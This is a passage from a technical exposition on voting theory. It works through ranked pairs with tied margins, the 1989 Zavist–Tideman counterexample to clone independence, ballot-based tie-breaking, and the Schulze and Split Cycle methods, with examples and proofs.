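If x beats every other candidate, no arrow points at x, so none of x's arrows can close a cycle. The procedure locks all of them, and x finishes first. Similarly, if every member of a group beats everyone outside it, no arrow leads into the group from outside, so the procedure locks every arrow leading out and ranks the whole group above everyone else. Contests involving outsiders cannot affect the order within the group, because a path that leaves it can never return. The Smith set is the smallest such group, so one can ignore everyone outside it when finding the winner.

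Monotonicity follows from the comparison of rankings. Suppose z wins, and let R be a surviving ranking with z at the top. R agrees with all of z's victories and overrides all of z's defeats. If a voter moves z up without reordering the other candidates, only z's margins can change, and only in z's favor. The majorities that R agrees with therefore stay the same or grow, and those it overrides stay the same, shrink, or become victories for z. No ranking was better than R before the change, so none is better now, which means R still survives and z still wins.

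To prove resolvability, suppose x is one of several tied candidates. Then some surviving ranking R has x at the top. Add one ballot identical to R. Every majority that R agrees with grows by one vote, every majority it overrides shrinks by one, and every zero margin becomes a one-vote majority that R agrees with. Before the new ballot, R did at least as well as any other ranking on the largest contest where they differed. R now does strictly better than all of them, so x is the only winner.

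Neither argument requires the margins to differ, so ranked pairs has both properties even when there are ties. Tideman also conjectured, wrongly, that no other anonymous and neutral rule based on the majority matrix combines independence of clones with these three properties.

### The 1987 rule for ties

Equal margins need no special treatment if the procedure can lock all the arrows that share a margin. When it can't, the original ranked pairs rule considers every possible order of those arrows. Each order leads to a ranking, and every candidate who finishes first in at least one ranking is a winner. If several rankings are still possible when the procedure reaches contests with a margin of zero, all of those rankings count.

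This can produce several winners, even with only three voters. In Tideman's example, the voters rank w > x > y > z, x > y > z > w, and z > y > w > x. The candidates y and z are clones. Both beat w, w beats x, x beats both y and z, and y beats z, each by a single vote.

Six contests with equal margins have 720 possible tie orders, but checking them all is unnecessary. When all margins are equal, a ranking is a possible outcome exactly when each candidate in it beats the next. If a candidate loses to the one directly below, swapping the two gives a better ranking. If each candidate beats the next, a tie order that begins with those three contests locks the entire ranking. Five rankings meet this condition: w > x > y > z, x > y > z > w, y > w > x > z, y > z > w > x, and z > w > x > y. Each candidate is first in at least one of them, so all four tie.

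An election usually has to end with one winner. Choosing among the tied candidates with equal probability would reward cloning, even though the set of tied winners satisfies independence of clones both with and without the second clone. With both y and z on the ballot, all four candidates tie, so the clones have a combined chance of 1/2. If either withdraws, the other three candidates form a cycle with equal margins and all tie, so the remaining clone's chance is 1/3.

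Tideman therefore proposed picking a voter at random and electing the tied candidate whom that voter ranks highest. In this example, the first voter would choose w, the second x and the third z. The clones' combined chance is 1/3, and it stays at 1/3 if z withdraws, because the third voter would then choose y. In general, the number of clones in the tie does not affect whether a voter prefers some clone to every tied outsider. If the chosen voter ranks several tied candidates equally at the top, a further random draw decides among them.

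The three-voter example also shows why the proof does not extend to all ties. A tie order that begins with z over w, w over x and x over y produces the ranking z > w > x > y, which puts both outsiders between the clones and puts z above y even though y beats z. This tie order treats the clones differently, because z's victory over w and y's defeat by x both come before y's victory over w and z's defeat by x.

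The first step of the proof would remove the outsiders from between the clones, using the largest margin between a clone and one of those outsiders. Here the clones beat w and lose to x by the same margin. Moving y up to just below z restores y's victory over w but overrides x's victory over y. Moving z down to just above y restores x's victory over z but overrides z's victory over w. Neither change makes a better ranking, so the clones can stay separated.

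This does not violate independence of clones, since a clone is among the winners whether one or both clones stand. But the rest of the proof fails without the first step, so the proof leaves open every election with a zero margin or with equal margins that clones don't account for. Tideman saw no good reason why ties should cause the rule to fail, and he searched for a counterexample without finding one. He conjectured that ranked pairs was independent of clones even with ties and invited others to prove or disprove it. Zavist and Tideman disproved it two years later.

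## The counterexample with tied margins (1989)

Separating the clones did no harm in Tideman's three-voter example. To disprove the conjecture, Zavist and Tideman needed an election in which some outsider can win only if the ranking separates the clones. Theirs has nine voters and seven candidates, two of whom, b and b′, are clones:

1. d > e > b > b′ > f > a > c
2. e > b > b′ > f > c > a > d
3. b > b′ > f > c > a > d > e
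4. c > f > a > d > e > b > b′
5. d > c > a > e > b > b′ > f
6. a > b′ > b > c > d > e > f
7. a > c > b′ > b > d > e > f
8. f > e > a > c > b′ > b > d
9. f > e > b′ > b > d > c > a

The published ninth ballot has a misprint, listing e twice and omitting c. The published margins show where c belongs. Given the other eight ballots, c's margins against d and a come out right only if the ninth voter puts c below d and above a, which is where the second e stands. With that correction, the ballots give exactly the published matrix:

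| | a | b | b′ | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| b | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| b′ | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| c | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| d | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| e | −1 | 3 | 3 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| f | 3 | −3 | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Every contest has a margin of 3 or 1. Writing a → d for the arrow from a to d, the ten arrows with a margin of 3 are:

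- a → d, b → d, b′ → d and c → d
- d → e
- e → b and e → b′
- b → f and b′ → f
- f → a

These arrows contain four cycles. Two are d → e → b → d and a → d → e → b → f → a, and the other two are the same with b′ in place of b. Ranked pairs therefore cannot lock all ten arrows, and the tie order affects which ones it skips. The important arrows among the eleven with a margin of 1 are a → b, b → c and c → a, which form another cycle.

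### How a wins with both clones

Since f beats a by 3, a can win only if the procedure refuses f → a. Zavist and Tideman use a tie order that starts with six other arrows:

| Margin | Arrows | Action | Locked path that forces a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a → d, b → d, c → d, d → e, e → b′, b′ → f | lock | |
| 3 | f → a | refuse | a → d → e → b′ → f |
| 3 | e → b | refuse | b → d → e |
| 3 | b′ → d | refuse | d → e → b′ |
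| 3 | b → f | lock | |
| 1 | a → b, b → c | lock | |
| 1 | c → a | refuse | a → b → c |

After the arrows with a margin of 3 have been considered, a, b and c are all above d, and the order below them is d > e > b′ > f. The top three are still unordered, and the margins in their cycle are equal, so the winner depends on how this second tie is broken. Taking a → b and b → c before c → a gives the ranking a > b > c > d > e > b′ > f, and a wins. The other eight arrows with a margin of 1 cannot change this ranking, because the locked arrows already order each of those pairs.

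### Why a cannot win without b′

Removing b′ leaves every other margin unchanged, but blocking f → a now requires a different path from a to f. The only remaining arrow with a margin of 3 into f comes from b, the only one into b comes from e, and the only one into e comes from d. The procedure must therefore lock a → d → e → b → f.

This puts b below c. No arrow to c has a margin of 3, so c → d cannot close a cycle at that stage and the procedure always locks it. When the procedure reaches the margins of 1, it cannot lock b → c, because that would close a cycle with the path c → d → e → b. It cannot lock f → c either, because the path continues to f. No other arrow points to c, so no path can lead from a to c, and the procedure locks c → a whatever the tie order. The ranking is c > a > d > e > b > f.

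Seven arrows with equal margins have 5,040 possible orders, but here they lead to only five sets of refusals:

| Refused arrows with margin 3 | Order after the other arrows with margin 3 | Possible winners |
|---|---|---|
| d → e | e > b > f > a > d, with c above d | c or e |
| e → b | b > f > a > d > e, with c above d | b |
| b → d and a → d | c > d > e > b > f > a | c |
| b → d and b → f | f > a > d > e > b, with c above d | f |
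| b → d and f → a | d > e > b > f, with a and c above d | c |

Original ranked pairs therefore produces a tie among b, c, e and f. With b′ on the ballot, a and b′ join the tie and only d loses. If b withdraws instead of b′, a again cannot win, because the two clones have the same margins against everyone else.

### How one tied choice affects later ones

*The Price of Neutrality for the Ranked Pairs Method*, by Brill and Fischer, describes a version in which refusing an arrow fixes the opposite order, so refusing f → a places a above f. A choice between two tied arrows can therefore create a locked path that settles many later contests, including ones with smaller margins.

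*Practical Algorithms for STV and Ranked Pairs with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking* (Wang, Sikdar and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example. The procedure has already locked D → C, and C → B and B → D are tied at the next margin. The three arrows form a cycle, so the procedure rejects whichever of the tied two it considers second. D wins if C → B is considered first, and B wins if B → D is.

The procedure divides the arrows into tiers with equal margins. Within a tier, it keeps adding arrows until every arrow left out would close a cycle. The order in which it adds them affects the result only by determining which arrows end up in the final set, and many orders produce the same set. Arrows that belong to no cycle among the locked and tied arrows, such as c → d in the 1989 election, are in every such set. Finding all the sets is closely related to the minimal feedback arc set problem, a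 standard problem in graph theory. This is the problem of finding a set of arrows whose removal eliminates every cycle, where putting any one of them back would create a cycle.

In the full 1989 election, the ten arrows with a margin of 3 have 3,628,800 possible orders but only eleven possible sets of refusals. Three of these include f → a:

- If the procedure also refuses b → d and b′ → d, both clones end up below e. As in the election without b′, c then finishes above a.
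- If it also refuses e → b and b′ → d, b ends up above d and b′ below e. This is the case in which a can win.
- If it also refuses e → b′ and b → d, the clones change places and a can again win.

So a can win only if the ranking separates the clones. The path from a to f, which blocks f → a, must pass through a clone ranked below c, and the path from a to c, which blocks c → a, must pass through a clone ranked above c. A single candidate cannot be ranked both below and above c, so it cannot be on both paths.

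### Why the extra clone can add winners

Zavist and Tideman also describe the possible outcomes without mentioning tie orders, as rankings they call stacks. A ranking is a stack if, whenever x is ranked above y, a downward path leads from x to y and every link in it is at least as strong as y's margin over x. In a > b > c > d > e > b′ > f, for example, f beats a by 3, but a reaches f through d, e and b′, and every link has a margin of 3. c beats a by 1, but a beats b by 1 and b beats c by 1.

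Every ranking that the procedure can produce is a stack. If x finishes above y although y beat x, the procedure skipped the arrow from y to x because it had already locked a path from x to y. It processed every arrow on that path earlier, so none has a smaller margin than the skipped arrow. Conversely, the procedure can produce any stack with a suitable tie order. One such order puts the arrows that agree with the stack before any others with the same margin. When the procedure reaches an arrow that disagrees with the stack, it has already locked a path in the other direction, so it skips that arrow.

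This lets us show that adding clones cannot remove an outsider from the set of tied winners. If an election with one clone standing in for the whole set has a stack with outsider z on top, we can replace the stand-in with a block of all the clones, ordered by a stack for the clones alone. Any path through the stand-in can go through one of the clones instead, with the same margins. Paths between two clones come from the clones' own stack. The expanded ranking is therefore also a stack, and z still wins. By the same reasoning, if the stand-in can win the smaller election, some clone can win the larger one.

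The reverse argument would replace the clones with a single candidate. This works if the clones are next to each other in the ranking, because any path through them becomes a path through that candidate. It fails for a > b > c > d > e > b′ > f, where the single candidate would have to be both above d and below e. With a pair of clones, an outsider may therefore join the tied winners when the second clone enters, as a does, but cannot drop out.

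### The broken condition

The election violates the second condition of independence of clones, because the outsider a is among the tied winners only when b′ is on the ballot. The first condition holds, since at least one clone is among the tied winners whether or not b′ is on the ballot.

The violation affects the final result even if a randomly chosen voter decides among the tied winners, as Tideman proposed. With b′ on the ballot, the sixth and seventh voters would choose a, so a wins with probability 2/9. Only the third voter would choose a clone, so the clones' combined probability is 1/9. Without b′, the sixth voter would choose b and the seventh c, so a cannot win and the remaining clone wins with probability 2/9. Nominating a second clone therefore halves the clones' chance of winning. The random choice can prevent this kind of effect only if cloning leaves the set of tied outsiders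 unchanged.

Both conditions fail if the procedure uses one fixed tie order instead of trying them all, and so elects only one candidate. Suppose the tie order elects a, and b′ then withdraws without changing the order of the remaining arrows. This way of breaking ties is consistent in the sense used by Döring and colleagues, which means that removing a candidate never changes the order of arrows between other candidates. The procedure again locks a → d, b → d, c → d and d → e, and it rejects e → b because of the path b → d → e. But now no path leads from a to f, so it locks both f → a and b → f. The ranking is b > f > c > a > d > e, and the winner changes from the outsider a to the clone b.

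### How narrow the exception is

The counterexample has no zero margins, so equal margins alone can cause a failure of independence of clones. But most equal margins don't cause one. A failure requires a ranking that separates clones, which is possible only under a more specific condition.

The first step of Tideman's 1987 proof moves one clone next to the other to get a better ranking. This step fails in only two cases. In the first, the clones beat one of the outsiders ranked between them and lose to another by the same margin, and they have no larger margin against any of the rest. In the second, the clones tie with all of those outsiders.

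In a > b > c > d > e > b′ > f, the clones beat d by 3 and lose to e by 3. If they beat d by 5 instead, moving b′ up to just below b would restore a majority of 5 and override none larger than 3, so the original ranking could not survive. Equal margins between outsiders cannot separate clones by themselves. A candidate also cannot create the necessary tie by nominating a clone, because the clone only copies margins that already exist. The 1989 repair derives the tie order from one voter's ballot, which keeps clones together even when the necessary tie occurs.

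Such coincidences become less common as the electorate grows. With random rankings, the chance that two particular margins are equal roughly halves when the number of voters quadruples. In *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?*, Xia (2020) proved that the chance of a tie for first place under minimax falls at this rate. For ranked pairs, Xia proved only upper and lower bounds, which imply that the chance falls no faster than that rate.

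Ties are much more common in small electorates. Wang and colleagues generated 40,000 random elections with ten candidates and ten voters each. In 14,875 of them, the algorithm reached a tie that simple shortcuts could not resolve, and more than 99% of those had at least two tied winners. The tie order therefore affected the winner in more than a third of the elections.

Results from real rankings are less extreme. Wang and colleagues used a public collection that includes political elections, movie rankings and sports competitions. Excluding cases where the computation timed out, original ranked pairs had a single winner in 93.2% of 307 cases with complete rankings and 89.4% of 161 cases with incomplete ones.

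With a pair of clones, the failure cannot occur when there is a single winner, because any outsider who can win without the second clone can also win with it. In the remaining cases, a failure would still require a pair of clones and the particular coincidence of margins that separates them, so failures should be much rarer than ties.

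## Breaking ties with one voter's ballot (1989)

In the seven-candidate election, a can win only because the tie order treats the clones b and b′ differently, putting {b,d} before {b,e} but {b′,e} before {b′,d}. As a result, b finishes above d while b′ finishes below e. Zavist and Tideman prevent this by requiring an impartial tie order. If such an order puts {w,z} before {x,z} for one candidate z, it must also put {w,y} before {x,y} for every other candidate y. The order that elects a breaks this rule when w is d, x is e, z is b and y is b′.

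### From a ballot to a tie order

One voter's ranking is enough to produce an impartial order:

1. Choose a voter. If that voter ranked some candidates as tied, put those candidates in random order. The resulting complete ranking is the tie-breaking ballot.
2. Write each pair with the candidate who is higher on the ballot first.
3. Sort the pairs by their first members, in ballot order. If two pairs have the same first member, sort them by their second members.
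4. If a pair has a margin of zero, treat its first member as the winner.

Larger margins still come before smaller ones, so the ballot matters only when margins are equal or zero. The ballot a > b > c puts pairs with equal margins in the order {a,b}, {a,c}, {b,c}. Adding a fourth candidate d at the bottom gives the order {a,b}, {a,c}, {a,d}, {b,c}, {b,d}, {c,d}.

The random step cannot separate clones. By definition, no voter ranks an outsider equal to a clone, so any group of tied candidates that includes a clone includes only clones. Shuffling the group therefore keeps the clones next to each other.

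To see that the order is impartial, suppose the ballot ranks w above x, and compare the pairs that each forms with a third candidate y:

- If y is above both, the two pairs are (y,w) and (y,x). They have the same first member, and w comes before x.
- If y is between them, the pairs are (w,y) and (y,x), and w comes before y.
- If y is below both, the pairs are (w,y) and (x,y), and w comes before x.

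The pair with w comes first in every case, so the choice of y makes no difference.

Zavist and Tideman don't say how to choose the voter. Brill and Fischer suggest a chairperson as one possibility. In a later book, Tideman still derives an order of pairs from an order of candidates, according to *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting Are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton, 2012).

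### The seven-candidate election again

The sixth voter's ballot is a > b′ > b > c > d > e > f. All the pairs that include a therefore come first among those with the same margin, followed by the remaining pairs that include b′, and so on:

| Margin | Arrows, in order | Action | Locked path that forces a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a → d, f → a, b′ → d, e → b′, b′ → f, b → d, e → b, b → f, c → d | lock | |
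| 3 | d → e | refuse | e → b → d |
| 1 | a → b′ | refuse | b′ → f → a |
| 1 | a → b | refuse | b → f → a |
| 1 | c → a | lock | |
| 1 | a → e | refuse | e → b → f → a |
| 1 | b → b′, b′ → c, b → c | lock | |
| 1 | c → e | refuse | e → b → c |
| 1 | f → c, f → d, e → f | lock | |

The final ranking is e > b > b′ > f > c > a > d, so e wins. The ballot ranks b′ above b, but b finishes higher because it beats b′ by one vote and no locked path leads from b′ to b.

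If b′ withdraws, the ballot becomes a > b > c > d > e > f. The procedure again locks every arrow with a margin of 3 except d → e. It then rejects a → b, a → e and c → e, and the ranking is e > b > f > c > a > d. The remaining candidates keep their order, and e still wins.

The other eight ballots are just as stable. The nine ballots lead to only three rankings:

| Voter whose ballot breaks ties | Refused arrows with margin 3 | Final ranking |
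|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 or 5 | e → b, e → b′ | b > b′ > f > c > a > d > e |
| 2, 8 or 9 | a → d, b → d, b′ → d | c > d > e > b > b′ > f > a |
| 3, 6 or 7 | d → e | e > b > b′ > f > c > a > d |

In each case, withdrawing b′ only deletes it from the ranking. If a random draw selects the voter, then b, c and e each win with probability 1/3, with or without b′.

Tideman's 1987 proposal also picks a voter at random, but asks that voter to choose among the tied winners. Brill and Fischer call the 1987 version *a posteriori* because it uses the ballot after the count, and the 1989 version *a priori* because it uses the ballot during the count. In this election, the 1987 version elects a with probability 2/9 when b′ stands and zero when b′ withdraws, while the 1989 version never elects a.

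Under the 1989 version, however, the chosen voter's last choice can win, as e does when the third voter's ballot breaks the ties. Because b and b′ are at the top of that ballot, the procedure considers their contests early, including their defeats by e. It considers e's defeat by d last among the contests with a margin of 3, after e → b → d is already locked. A high place on the ballot brings forward a candidate's losses as well as wins, and it helps the candidate directly only when a margin is zero.

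None of the nine ballots elects its voter's first or second choice. Under the 1987 version, the first voter's ballot would elect their second choice, e, the fifth voter's would elect their second choice, c, and each of the other seven would elect its voter's first choice. If the purpose were to let one voter settle a tie according to their wishes, the 1987 version would be better, but its set of tied winners may already depend on a clone.

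Using one ballot also makes the rule non-anonymous, because swapping the chosen voter's ballot with another voter's can change the winner. Drawing the voter at random gives everyone the same chance of breaking the tie, but it makes the result partly random. Holliday and Pacuit point out that the 1989 rule is already probabilistic if the chosen ballot contains ties. They also report that Tideman suggested restoring anonymity without a draw by accepting every candidate who would win with some voter's ballot as the tiebreaker.

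### Stacks and tie orders

Zavist and Tideman's proof has two parts. One follows the order in which the procedure considers pairs and shows that an impartial tie order keeps clones together. The other uses stacks to compare the elections with and without a clone.

In a stack, every candidate x has a downward path to each lower candidate y in which every link is at least as strong as y's margin over x, M(y,x). Zavist and Tideman say that x "attains" y. If x beats or ties y, the single step from x to y is enough, because M(x,y) is at least zero and M(y,x) is at most zero.

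Only pairs in which the lower-ranked candidate won need a longer path. The ranking e > b > b′ > f > c > a > d has five such pairs: d beats e by 3, a beats e, b and b′ by 1 each, and c beats e by 1. These are the arrows that the procedure did not lock, and the locked paths in the table show how the higher-ranked candidate attains the lower one. For instance, e attains d through b, since both steps have a margin of 3.

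Brill and Fischer describe a quick test of whether a proposed ranking is a stack. The ranking passes if, for every x ranked above y, a path leads down the ranking from x to y using only steps with margins of at least M(y,x).

Ranked pairs can produce every stack under some tie order, and no other ranking. This remains true when some margins are zero, provided the tie order may direct those pairs as the stack does. But the tie order that produces a given stack need not be impartial. The ranking a > b > c > d > e > b′ > f is a stack, so some tie order produces it, but it puts outsiders between b and b′. The proof of clone independence therefore needs to exclude such stacks.

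### Why outsiders cannot separate clones

Suppose an impartial order produced a ranking with outsiders between two clones. Then there are clones c and c′, with c above c′, that have at least one outsider and no other clones between them. Let o be the outsider between them whose contest with c′ the procedure considers first.

The contest between o and c must then also come before c's contests with the rest of these outsiders. The two clones have the same margin against each outsider, so sorting by margin puts their contests in the same order. If two of the outsiders have equal margins, impartiality guarantees that the tie order puts their contests with c in the same order as their contests with c′.

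The arrow between o and c′ must point from o to c′. If it pointed the other way, the procedure must have rejected it, since o finishes higher, so there would be a locked path from o down to c′. The last step on that path would come from another outsider in the gap, and the procedure would have processed that outsider's contest with c′ before o's, which contradicts the fact that o's was the first.

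A similar argument applies to c and o. If the arrow pointed from o to c, the procedure could have rejected it only because of a locked path from c down to o. The first step on that path would lead to another outsider in the gap, whose contest with c would have come before o's. So the arrow must point from c to o.

If the margin weren't zero, c would beat o while o beat c′, which is impossible because clones have the same margin against o.

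If the margin between an outsider o and the clones is zero, the majority matrix doesn't prevent o from finishing between clones c and c′, because the tie-breaking ballot decides the direction of each tied pair. For o to finish there, that ballot would have to rank c above o and o above c′. But it is a real voter's ballot, with any ties broken without separating clones, so it cannot place an outsider between clones, and no outsider can finish between them.

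Impartiality alone would not guarantee clone independence when margins are zero. Suppose two voters rank c > c′ > o and o > c′ > c, so that all three margins are zero. If the procedure directed the ties as c → o, o → c′ and c → c′, it would rank c > o > c′. The clone c would win, but if c withdrew, o would beat c′. A fixed list of candidates, drawn up without regard to the ballots, could produce this result. Breaking the ties with either voter's ballot avoids it, because a clone wins under the first ballot whether or not c stands, and o wins under the second in both cases.

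### Combining and splitting stacks

Zavist and Tideman next compare the full election with a smaller one that keeps only one candidate from the clone set. Replacing that candidate, in any stack for the smaller election, with a block of all the clones, ordered by their own stack, produces a stack for the full election.

For example, e > b > f > c > a > d is a stack for the seven-candidate election without b′, and b > b′ is a stack for the two clones. Together they give e > b > b′ > f > c > a > d.

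A stack for the full election also splits into two smaller stacks if its clones are ranked together in one block. A downward path from one clone to another cannot leave the block and return, so it passes only through clones. The order of the clones within the block is therefore a stack for the clones alone.

Replacing the block with the stand-in gives a stack for the smaller election, because any clones on a path are consecutive and the stand-in can replace them all.

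So an outsider is first in some stack that keeps the clones together exactly when it is first in some stack for the smaller election. Likewise, some clone is first in such a stack exactly when the stand-in is first in some stack for the smaller election. Both statements remain true after a clone withdraws, because the same stand-in can represent the remaining clones.

These results show that a cannot win the seven-candidate election under any ballot that keeps b and b′ together, even one that nobody cast. If a won under such a ballot, the resulting stack would keep the clones together. Replacing them with b would give a stack with a at the top, but a cannot win under any tie order when b′ is absent.

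### One ballot before and after

Zavist and Tideman conclude that ranked pairs with an impartial tie order is completely independent of clones. Their argument doesn't quite establish this for a rule that uses one tie order and elects one candidate. It shows that the same outsiders can be first in stacks that keep the clones together, with or without a particular clone, but not that a fixed tie order chooses the same outsider in both cases.

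In the seven-candidate election, b, c, e and f can each be first in a stack of this kind, both with and without b′. This match alone does not rule out a tie order that elects e when b′ stands and c when b′ withdraws. The calculation for the nine ballots shows that this does not happen in this election, but a general proof must compare the two counts directly.

The gap matters because some impartial orders really do fail. Consider six voters and five candidates, with clones c and c′:

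- Two voters rank x > y > c > c′ > z.
- One ranks y > c > c′ > z > x.
- Two rank c > c′ > z > x > y.
- One ranks z > x > y > c > c′.

Here x beats y by 4, y beats both clones by 2, both clones beat z by 4, and z beats x by 2. Clone c beats c′ by 6, and the remaining margins are zero. The procedure first locks the arrows with margins of 6 and 4, so the outcome depends on which contest with a margin of 2 it considers next.

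A different tie order can be constructed from one of the first two voters' ballots by assigning 0 to x, 3 to y, 4 to c, 6 to c′ and 8 to z, then sorting the pairs by the sum of their two numbers, smallest first. This order is impartial, because adding the same opponent's number to two candidates' numbers never changes which is smaller. The sums for the three important pairs are 7 for {y,c}, 8 for {x,z} and 9 for {y,c′}.

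When both clones run, the procedure first locks y → c. It then skips z → x, which would form a cycle with the path x → y → c → z. Next it locks y → c′, and the ranking is x > y > c > c′ > z, so x wins.

If c withdraws, {x,z} comes before {y,c′}. The procedure locks z → x and then skips y → c′, which would form a cycle with the path c′ → z → x → y. The ranking becomes c′ > z > x > y, so c′ wins. Removing one clone changes the winner from an outsider to the other clone, although the remaining pairs keep their order and the clones were together in both rankings.

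The tie order that Zavist and Tideman derive from the same ballot avoids this. It puts {x,z} before both {y,c} and {y,c′} because the ballot ranks x first. The procedure therefore locks z → x and skips both of y's victories over the clones. The ranking is c > c′ > z > x > y, and if c withdraws, c′ wins.

Their construction never places a contest between two outsiders between {o,c} and {o,c′}, where c and c′ are clones and o is an outsider. If the ballot ranks o above the clones, any pair in between consists of o and another clone. If it ranks o below them, any pair in between has a clone as its first member. A clone's withdrawal therefore cannot move a contest between outsiders from one side of the clones' contest with o to the other.

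A complete proof must also show that the order of the clones' contests with different outsiders cannot change the result. If the ballot ranks c > c′ > p > o, for instance, {c,o} comes before {c′,p}, although each clone's contest with p comes before its own contest with o. Berker and colleagues gave such a proof in 2025 for any fixed voter's ballot.

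## Path-based methods that need no tie order (1997 to 2023)

Ranked pairs needs a tie order because it considers arrows one at a time, and each arrow it locks can rule out later ones. Schulze's method and Split Cycle consider all the arrows at once. They compare a majority with the paths that lead back from the loser to the winner, as in the definition of a stack, but they don't fit all those paths into one ranking.

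### Schulze's method

*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) describes a method that Schulze first proposed in 1997. Members of the Election-Methods mailing list discussed it over the following year. Schulze presents it as a slight modification of minimax and cites random simulations in which the two methods agreed almost 99% of the time. The Debian software project adopted it in 2003 by 144 votes to 16, and Schulze counted more than 200 organizations using it by October 2026.

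The strength of a path is the smallest margin along it. Let P(x,y) be the strength of the strongest path from x to y, or 0 if there is no path. Candidate x disqualifies y if P(x,y) > P(y,x), and the winners are the candidates whom no other candidate disqualifies.

There is always at least one winner, because disqualification is transitive. A path from x to y followed by a path from y to z is a path from x to z, so P(x,z) is at least as large as the smaller of P(x,y) and P(y,z). Suppose x disqualifies y and y disqualifies z, but x does not disqualify z. Then P(z,x) is also at least as large as the smaller of P(x,y) and P(y,z).

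If P(x,y) is the smaller of the two, the route from y through z to x is at least as strong as P(x,y), so x could not have disqualified y. If P(y,z) is the smaller, the route from z through x to y is at least as strong as P(y,z), so y could not have disqualified z.

A standard procedure, the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, finds all the strengths:

1. Make a table with M(x,y) in row x and column y, replacing negative margins with 0.
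2. Choose one candidate as a stopover. For every x and y, take the smaller of the entries from x to the stopover and from the stopover to y. If it is larger than the entry from x to y, replace that entry with it.
3. Repeat step 2 with every other candidate as the stopover.

After each round, the table holds the strength of the strongest path that uses only the intermediate candidates tried so far. Seven candidates require 210 comparisons, and this count grows roughly with the cube of the number of candidates.

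Consider again the four-candidate election from Aazami and Bray, in which ranked pairs elects a. The arrows are a → c (11), c → d (9), d → a (7), b → c (5), b → d (3) and a → b (1). The algorithm gives these strengths:

| From | to a | to b | to c | to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| b | 5 | – | 5 | 5 |
| c | 7 | 1 | – | 9 |
| d | 7 | 1 | 7 | – |

The path b → c → d → a has a strength of 5, and every path to b ends with the one-vote arrow from a. So b disqualifies every other candidate and wins.

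Schulze also allows other measures of a victory's strength, such as the number of votes for the winner. If every voter ranks all the candidates without ties, these measures put the victories in the same order as margins do.

### Split Cycle and immunity

Holliday and Pacuit, who call Schulze's method Beat Path, proposed Split Cycle in 2020 and published it in 2023. It has two steps:

1. In every cycle, mark the arrow with the smallest margin, or all such arrows if several are equal.
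2. After checking every cycle, drop all the marked arrows. The remaining arrows count as defeats, and every undefeated candidate wins.

The four-candidate election has three cycles. In a → c → d → a, the weakest arrow is d → a. In the other two, a → b → d → a and a → b → c → d → a, it is a → b. Dropping both arrows leaves c and d defeated, so a and b tie. The remaining arrows can never form a cycle, because step 1 marks the weakest arrow in every cycle, so at least one candidate is always undefeated.

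A quicker test uses the table of path strengths instead of listing the cycles. An arrow from x to y forms a cycle with any path from y back to x. The arrow is the weakest in that cycle, or tied for weakest, exactly when the path back is at least as strong as the arrow. So x defeats y if M(x,y) is positive and greater than P(y,x). A candidate is immune, and therefore wins, if for each candidate who beats it, it has a path back at least as strong as the arrow against it.

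After posting a draft, Holliday and Pacuit learned that Jobst Heitzig had described an "immune set" on the Election-Methods list in 2004. Heitzig's definition required a stronger path back, and replacing "stronger" with "at least as strong" gives Split Cycle. The difference matters when margins are equal. In a three-way cycle, for example, no candidate would then have a stronger path back, so none would be immune under Heitzig's definition.

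Every winner under original ranked pairs is also a Split Cycle winner, because it is at the top of a stack and so has a strong enough path to every other candidate. Schulze's winners are also Split Cycle winners. If x defeats y under Split Cycle, then P(x,y) is at least M(x,y), which is greater than P(y,x), so x also disqualifies y under Schulze's method. Ranked pairs and Schulze's method can still choose different Split Cycle winners. In the four-candidate election, ranked pairs chooses a and Schulze's method chooses b.

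### Why clones cannot change the result

If a path between two outsiders passes through one or more clones, a single clone can replace everything from the first clone to the last, including any outsiders in between. The arrow into this clone has the same margin as the arrow into the first one, and the arrow out has the same margin as the arrow out of the last one. Every margin in the new path was already in the old one, so the new path is at least as strong.

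For example, if c₁ and c₂ are clones, the path x → c₁ → c₂ → y can be shortened to x → c₁ → y or x → c₂ → y, so the margin between c₁ and c₂ no longer matters. If a path begins at a clone, one can drop everything before its last clone and replace that clone with any other. If a path ends at a clone, one can stop at its first clone and replace that clone with any other.

As a result, when a clone withdraws and at least one other clone remains, the strength of the strongest path between any two outsiders stays the same. The strength of the strongest path between an outsider and a remaining clone also stays the same in each direction, and for a given outsider and direction it is the same for every clone.

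Under Schulze's method, an outsider therefore disqualifies either all the clones or none of them, and either all the clones disqualify a given outsider or none do. A clone's withdrawal does not change which outsiders disqualify the clones or which outsiders the clones disqualify, so the same outsiders win before and after. If an outsider disqualifies the clones, no clone wins in either election. Otherwise only another clone can disqualify a clone, and since disqualifications cannot form a cycle, at least one clone wins in each election.

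The proof for Split Cycle is the same, with "defeats" in place of "disqualifies". Split Cycle's test also uses direct margins, but all the clones have the same margin against any given outsider. Holliday and Pacuit give an equivalent proof that replaces the clones in a cycle with one clone.

These arguments still hold when some margins are equal. A strongest path depends only on the sizes of the margins, so there is no need to put equal margins in order, as there is in ranked pairs. Ties can still produce several winners, but cloning does not change which outsiders are among them. The arguments also hold when some margins are zero, because if one clone ties with an outsider, every clone does.

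Clone independence does not determine which clone should win. In the 48-voter election, both methods declare a tie between the clones v and w even though v beats w by 2. Berker and colleagues found that most of the clone-independent rules they studied can fail to choose the right clone.

*Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover* (2021) reports machine-checked proofs of most of the results on Split Cycle, including the equivalence of the cycle test and the path test. For his own method, Schulze cites work from 2017 to 2022 that uses Coq, another program for checking proofs.

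### The 1989 election without a tie order

In Zavist and Tideman's seven-candidate election, every margin in the cycle a → d → e → b → f → a is 3. The clone b′ can replace b in the cycle, so all the candidates except c can reach one another by paths of strength 3. Candidate c can also reach them at that strength because it beats d by 3. But c loses only to b, b′ and f, each by one vote, so no path to c is stronger than 1. Under Schulze's method, c therefore disqualifies every other candidate by 3 to 1. Withdrawing b′ leaves the cycle through b intact, so c still wins alone.

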